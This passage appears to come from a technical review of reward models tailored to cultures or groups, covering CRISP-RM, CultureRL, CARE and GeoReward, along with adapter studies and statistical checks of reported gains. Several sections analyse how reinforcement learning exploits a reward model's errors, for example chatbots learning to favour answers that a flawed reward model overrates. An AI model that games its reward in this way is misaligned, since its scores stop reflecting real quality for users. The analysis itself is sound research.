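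Fitting a model to one person can also damage its general ability, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it again on RewardBench. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% in models fitted to simulated users, but stayed roughly stable in those fitted to summary annotators. A model fitted to a country could get better at predicting local taste but start scoring wrong solutions to maths problems above correct ones. Running a general benchmark before and after fine-tuning would catch this.

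Reward features offer a possible safeguard. According to the reward-feature paper, developers can add their own features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. They could then keep the weights on those features the same for every group and let only the other weights vary.

### Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained small language models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, a task related to, but distinct from, reward modelling. They used 29,095 labelled prompts and usually ran each setting 15 times. Full fine-tuning changed all 396 million weights, while the adapters had about 8 million.

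With an encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt at once, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and the adapter 82.6% at conventional learning rates (the size of each training step). After the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each method, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and the adapter 84.4%, equivalent within the 2-point margin they had set in advance. The adapter was far more sensitive to the learning rate, and its validation accuracy fell to 68.0% at five times the conventional rate.

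Full fine-tuning also led by nearly 3 points on a decoder, the type of model that generates text, but the researchers didn't tune the learning rates there. The gap disappeared when they trained both versions to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict. Adding the reason raised the adapter's accuracy by 4.0 points, while adding a meaningless sentence of the same length had no such effect.

Replacing a written verdict with a classification head changed accuracy by less than a point, which makes the 11-point gain from a head in GeoReward, the advertising study, look even odder. Repeated runs of the same adapter typically differed by about 2 points at conventional rates, far more than the gain from any single GeoReward component.

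Adapters didn't prevent the models from becoming too specialised. After training, the small models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and the two highest rates were for models trained with adapters. The researchers also prompted an 8-billion-parameter model without further training, and it wrongly flagged 2% to 3%.

Which weights change may matter as much as how many, as Chang and Chen found when they froze the visual layer of their reward model for cultural images. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports that in the related task of predicting how people vote on opinion statements, a small projection of a frozen model's features worked better than tuning the model itself. However, the projection was trained on real votes on the topic, while the tuned model seems to have been trained on synthetic examples, so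 the projection's advantage may come from better data.

### One adapter per culture

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate low-rank adapter for each of ten cultures, though again not for a reward model. They used training data from the World Values Survey and tested whether the adapted model could judge if a text was offensive in a given culture. They tested every adapter on every culture, which shows whether the Korean adapter, for instance, is the best one for Korean texts.

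The adapter trained for a culture was often not the best one for that culture. The researchers divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results, so a score of 1 would mean that every adapter was the best for its own culture. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.76. Adding short stories about social norms to the survey data raised this to 0.89.

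A high score on this measure is hard to interpret, because ten identical adapters would also score 1. The adapters for a Qwen model scored 0.92 with survey data alone, which could mean they had learned the right cultures or that they barely differed. A low score is more informative, because it means adapters for other cultures often did much better.

Some of the improvement on the offensiveness test had little to do with culture. The Llama models gave fewer unusable answers after training, so they seem to have learned to follow the answer format. The adapters also changed the models' general knowledge. The base Llama model scored 35.1 on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. With the adapters, its score ranged from 19.7 (Turkish) to 48.7 (Bengali).

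The same cross-test would work for reward models. For example, it could show whether the seven countries in the SCPO study need separate models or could share one adapter.

### Examples in the prompt

Putting a group's past choices in the prompt needs the least preparation, but it has worked badly so far. In the reward-feature study, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o received ten of a simulated user's choices and predicted the next ones no better than chance. Dong and colleagues retrieved the three most similar past choices for each new prompt, and their 7-billion-parameter model also performed close to chance. These models are all old, and current ones may be better at inferring preferences from examples.

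Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a reward model can't in general adapt to an unfamiliar person from pairwise choices in its input, even with unlimited examples. Their theorem's main assumptions are that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that their rewards are weighted sums of features already available to the reward model, and that the reward model is a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention.

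Such a transformer reduces a person's choices to an average. For each pair, it takes the difference $d$ between the two answers' features, reverses its sign if the person chose the first answer, and averages the results. With enough examples, the average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d\cdot\theta\right) d\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the person's true weights. To predict new choices correctly, the transformer must recover $\theta$ by multiplying this average by a fixed matrix that it learned in training. But the tanh function flattens out as preferences get stronger, so no single matrix can undo it for everyone.

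Suppose the features are brevity and politeness, and each example pair differs by one unit in just one of them. A person who gives politeness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 4 produces tanh values of 0.46 and 0.96. If the matrix scales both features equally, this person appears to care only about twice as much about brevity as about politeness, instead of four times as much. The transformer will then predict the wrong preference for some pairs in which one answer is briefer and the other is more polite. Different multipliers for the two features could correct this, but they would make the predictions worse for someone with the opposite priorities.

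Sun and colleagues' theorem is narrower than the claim, because it proves only that one simplified architecture can't recover the weights from the choices. They acknowledge that extending the proof to ordinary transformers remains an open problem. The choices do contain enough information, since logistic regression on the same features and choices would recover the weights given enough data. LoRe and the reward-feature model adapt to new people this way.

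Their way around the obstacle is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model, people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If $z$ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and $t$ is the response time, the difference in reward is

$$r_1 - r_0 = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

When this difference doubles from 2 to 4, the share of people choosing the better answer rises only from 88% to 98%, but the average time they take to choose falls by more than a third. Dividing choices by times removes this flattening in the choice share, so a fixed matrix can recover the weights.

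Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small and very old language model. On simulated choices, accuracy for a new type of person was 69.4% without response times and 87.5% with them. On data from 42 people choosing between foods, with 16 examples in the input, accuracy on people outside the training group rose from 63.1% to 70.5%.

Response times may be harder to use for chatbot answers, because long answers take longer to read regardless of which one a person prefers. The researchers also average the times of several people who share the same preferences, and they acknowledge that reliable times can be hard to collect. Some niche datasets already record preference strength in other ways, such as PRISM's slider ratings or the gap between two images' click rates. Both are noisy, but a developer could use this existing data to test whether adding them to the examples helps.

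## Does a better niche reward model produce better outputs?

A reward model that predicts a group's choices well is of little use to the group unless training on its scores improves a model's outputs. Higher pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee better outputs, because training reinforces outputs that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates any answer that ends with "but do check local customs", and 1% of a chatbot's answers end that way. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 2 points. But if the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, about 15% of the time at least one will have this ending, and the reward model will pick an answer that does. With reinforcement learning, the chatbot can learn to end every answer this way. A reward model with lower accuracy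 but no such flaw might therefore train a better chatbot.

The reward model's own score can't show whether training worked either, because training raises that score whether the outputs get better or only exploit the reward model's errors. Independent judges, ideally people from the group concerned, can tell the difference.

In practice, a reward model's accuracy seems to be related to output quality. When Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, the reward models with higher CARB scores generally produced better results. The studies below cover particular niche rewards.

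### How CRISP built its reward model

Yuan and colleagues wanted a reward model for situations where a custom matters but nobody mentions it. They collected 1,629 norms from three existing datasets, covering 19 cultures. They used GPT-5.5 to generate up to three settings for each norm, and a language model to turn each setting into a story that ends with a decision. In one story, colleagues in a German office give someone a farewell gift, and the question is whether to open it right away.

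One copy of GPT-5.5 then tried to answer without seeing the norm, while other copies checked the result and revised the story. The researchers kept a story only if the first copy inferred the norm and acted on it within five rounds. This filter removes stories with too few clues, but it also favours customs that GPT-5.5 already learned in training.

To get preference pairs, the researchers collected answers from ten language models and generated others that were meant to be better or worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the norm and rated each answer from 1 to 5. The higher-rated answer in each pair counts as preferred. The researchers then trained two scalar models, the larger with 4 billion parameters, on up to eight pairs from each of 3,521 training questions, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model, CRISP-RM, was therefore trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments rather than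 those of people in 19 cultures.

Two human annotators also rated 100 answers. They agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 and 0.70). But they could see the written norm when rating, and two people can't belong to all 19 cultures. Yuan and colleagues don't report the annotators' backgrounds. The check suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol applies a written norm much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether the norm describes the culture correctly.

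### Picking the best answer with CRISP-RM

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Yuan and colleagues tried this with answers from six chatbots:

| Answer chosen by | NormCompass, best of 8 | NormCompass, best of 16 | CultureForest, best of 8 | CultureForest, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
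| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| CRISP-RM (4B) | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |

NormCompass has 222 questions, which the researchers made the same way as the training questions but from different norms. GPT-5.6 Sol rates the answers, which gives CRISP-RM an advantage because it learned from that same model. CultureForest is a better test because it has its own verifier, a model that compares each answer with three norms, although two of CRISP's authors also helped build it. On CultureForest, the answers CRISP-RM picked scored 3.3 points higher than randomly picked ones.

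All seven general reward models in the comparison did worse on CultureForest when choosing from 16 answers instead of 8. We'd expect this if they score answers on something other than cultural fit, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer with a high score.

Politeness may be part of what general reward models prefer. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write sets of three answers that were similar in tone and length. One answer followed the norm, one was vague, and one broke the norm. General models could often distinguish the answer that followed the norm from the vague one, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing it from the one that broke the norm. In the German office scenario, the norm is to open the gift in front of everyone, but the general models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

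### Training chatbots with CRISP-RM

Yuan and colleagues then used GRPO, the algorithm behind Think-as-Locals, to train three chatbots with different rewards. The table shows their scores on CultureForest:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.18 | 60.07 | 39.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 23.96 | 29.39 | 31.92 |
| CuSiR | 24.52 | 26.13 | 20.99 |
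| CRISP-RM | 57.60 | 60.08 | 51.79 |
| CRISP-RM with norm supervision | 60.28 | 58.75 | 53.72 |

Training with Skywork, the general reward model, lowered the scores by 8 to 32 points. Using it only to pick from 16 finished answers lowered them by 1.6 points. This fits the idea that training exploits the reward model's errors, and that these errors matter much less when the model only compares existing answers.

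The collapse on CultureForest would have been easy to miss on NormCompass, where two of the three chatbots trained with Skywork improved. Formatting errors don't explain the disagreement, because the CultureForest scores stay low even when the researchers exclude unreadable answers. Yuan and colleagues show that the scores fell progressively during training, but they don't say what changed in the answers. Some of the drop could come from a writing style that CultureForest's verifier handles badly.

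CuSiR combines ratings for cultural fit, social behaviour and politeness from an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model is given the correct norm when it rates cultural fit, but the chatbots trained on the combined ratings still collapsed. Giving a weak judge the right norm evidently isn't enough to make its ratings safe to train on.

Training with CRISP-RM avoided the collapse, but only the weakest chatbot improved much. The chatbot's score rose by 11.9 points, partly because its formatting improved. Before training, about 15% of its answers were unreadable and counted as zero. Excluding unreadable answers, the gain is 9.2 points. Selection seems to have worked better than training for Qwen3-8B, which gained nothing from training but had improved from 59.6 to 61.6 when CRISP-RM picked the best of eight answers.

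On NormCompass, all three chatbots improved by 0.24 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. This is weaker evidence because CRISP-RM learned from ratings by the same judge that scored the responses. Scores on CulShield, a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge, rose by 4.5 to 7.1 points. Training with Skywork also raised them by 2.8 to 5.9 points, so much of the gain may not depend on a cultural reward.

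The norm supervision in the table's last row comes from a second model, which is given the correct norm and estimates the probability that an answer and its explanation are based on it. The researchers add a fraction of this probability to the reward. This addition improved two chatbots' results on CultureForest but lowered Qwen3-8B's score, mainly because of formatting errors. With unreadable answers excluded, Qwen3-8B scored 61.24 after training, compared with 60.69 before. The method requires a correct norm for every training question.

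Training may also have made answers worse when they were already good. On NormCompass questions where the original chatbot had clearly recognised the norm, training with CRISP-RM lowered the average rating from 4.77 to 4.44. The average rose from 2.29 to 3.17 on questions where the chatbot had missed the norm. Chance probably explains part of both changes, because the researchers used only one answer per question, and an unusually good or bad first answer tends to be followed by a more typical one.

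### CultureRL rewards agreement with a survey

A developer can also skip training a reward model and have an existing chatbot check answers against a list of norms. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this by taking 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ and turning each country's most common answer into a statement. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

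During training, GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the statements on the closest topic. The reward is −1 if the answer contradicts any statement, +1 if it supports at least one and contradicts none, and 0 if it is unrelated. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 500 questions for each of nine countries.

This reward treats the most common view as the view of the whole country. If 60% of Iraqis agree with a statement, the chatbot gets the highest reward by agreeing every time, so its answers never reflect the views of the other 40%.

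Zhao and colleagues compared their method, CultureRL, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. For models trained on all nine countries together, average similarity to the national survey responses rose from 72.5% before training to 82.8% with CultureRL and 79.5% with supervised fine-tuning. But the reward and the test both came from that survey. Detecting offensive content in nine languages is a more independent test, and CultureRL's average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 48.2, compared with 42.1 for supervised fine-tuning. However, half of that advantage comes from Chinese, and better detection doesn't mean that the chatbot writes better answers.

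To test written answers, the researchers had GPT-4o compare responses to 100 questions from PRISM. It preferred CultureRL to supervised fine-tuning for most countries. However, its prompt included the country's survey statements, so the comparison measured much the same thing that the reward had encouraged. One question asks whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The Iraqi version of CultureRL answers with a firm yes, while the fine-tuned model's answer acknowledges that the person might feel conflicted. A judge told that Iraqis value family duty will favour the first answer, but an Iraqi in that situation might not.

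Human annotators checked only the reward, and only for China. GPT-4o-mini's verdict, which served as the reward, matched the human label on 81% of 101 answers. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the annotators were Chinese.

The choice of norms greatly affected the survey score in some countries. For Iraq, the score was 86.4% when GPT-4o-mini was given all the statements on the closest topic, but 72.3% when it was given the five statements most similar to the question. The researchers didn't measure the reward's accuracy in each version, so this difference doesn't show that a more accurate reward caused the better result.

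### CARE trains on native speakers' judgments

CRISP-RM and CultureRL both use a language model in place of people. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ratings from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, who scored about 31,700 answers to 3,490 cultural questions from 1 to 10. Most of the answers came from nine language models. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters did the main rating. When others rated a sample of 75 questions per person, agreement was high (alpha between 0.84 and 0.92).

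The researchers trained chatbots directly on these ratings, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score

$$\beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training answers $x$ with $y$, $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer's score rises as the chatbot becomes more likely to write it than the original was. DPO then puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry loss.

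The chatbot learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can't search for new ones that a reward model wrongly scores highly. It can still learn irrelevant features of the preferred answers, such as their length.

Guo and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-rated answer to each question. With 2,914 training questions, that makes about 2,900 pairs, far fewer than the number of ratings suggests. The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 test questions per culture, before and after training:

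| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, though some barely moved. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with a better grasp of a culture benefit more. Mistral fits this pattern, but Llama started second-worst in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese and gained the most in all three.

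The CARE paper also reports that its dataset worked better than general preference data, even when the general dataset was much larger. For Japanese, CARE has 757 training questions, while one general dataset has 12,900 pairs. That general dataset consists of translated synthetic preferences, so CARE's advantage could come from its human labels as well as its cultural content.

Adding questions about foreign cultures improved results on local ones. For example, the Arabic score rose from 2.98 to 3.50. The same native speakers rated both kinds of question, so this doesn't test conflicting preferences.

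Native speakers rated the answers in CARE's training data, which makes that data better evidence of a culture's preferences than CRISP's or CultureRL's. But their ratings don't show how much they would like the answers that the trained chatbots write.

### GeoReward's advertising images

Liu and colleagues used GeoReward to train an image generator for the ten advertising markets. A version of Qwen2-VL writes two background descriptions for a product and country. Stable Diffusion XL, an image model, draws both, using an outline of the product to preserve its shape. GeoReward picks the image it predicts will get more clicks, and DPO trains the Qwen2-VL model to be more likely to write the winning description. In the examples, sneakers and a car appear among Parisian buildings for France, wooden interiors for Korea and tropical coasts for Brazil.

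The researchers used GeoReward to compare each generated image with the real advertisement that had won more clicks in that country. The generated image won 56.04% of comparisons before training and 59.60% after. This test is circular because the image generator was trained to produce images that GeoReward rates highly. GeoReward also correctly predicts the winner between two real images only 60.37% of the time, and it may be less accurate on generated ones.

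Australia accounts for a third of the total gain. The generator's score there rose by 11.9 points, compared with an average of 2.6 in the other nine countries.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern about circularity and also ran an online test. For one week, the shopping platform randomly showed users in the ten countries images made by the generator either before or after this training. Unlike in the CRISP and CultureRL evaluations, people in the target countries judged the outputs, though only by clicking. Across more than 6 million impressions, click-through rate rose by an average of 1.1%, ranging from 0.7% in Saudi Arabia to 1.4% in Korea. Australia's rise was also 1.1%, no more than the average, despite the large rise in GeoReward's score there.

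The test didn't include a generator trained with a simpler reward model, such as the version with only a classification head, so it can't show whether GeoReward's extra components led to better images.

The researchers call the improvements statistically significant in every country, but they give no click rates, margins of error or details of a test. They also don't say whether 1.1% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, and elsewhere in the paper they use the percent sign for both. A click rate of 3% would rise to about 3.03% if the gain is relative, or to 4.1% if it is in percentage points.

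We can estimate the uncertainty under the relative reading. If each version gets $n$ impressions and a share $p$ of them lead to clicks, the standard error of the relative gain is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{pn}}.$$

If 3% of impressions lead to clicks and the platform split 6 million impressions evenly between countries and versions, each version would get 300,000 impressions per country, and the standard error of one country's gain would be about 1.5%. Korea's gain of 1.4% would then have a 95% interval from about −1.5% to 4.3%, and no single country's gain would be significant. Korea's gain would be significant only if the click rate were above about 12%, and Saudi Arabia's only if it were above about a third.

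Pooling the countries lowers the standard error to about 0.5%, which gives the average gain an interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.0%. That gain would be barely significant, and it wouldn't be significant if the click rate were 1%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these estimates treat every impression as independent and the same person may see several images.

The ten results also vary surprisingly little. With a standard error of 1.5%, chance alone should give them a standard deviation of about 1.5%, even if the true gain were the same everywhere, but their standard deviation is 0.24%. Even a click rate of 10% would imply a standard error of about 0.8%. So if the gains are relative, they are hard to explain as simple differences in click rates, unless Liu and colleagues made an adjustment they don't describe.

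The percentage-point reading fits both the similar results and the claim of significance, because at a 3% click rate the standard error for one country would be only about 0.04 points. But clicks would then have risen by more than a third, which is a lot to expect from a new background.
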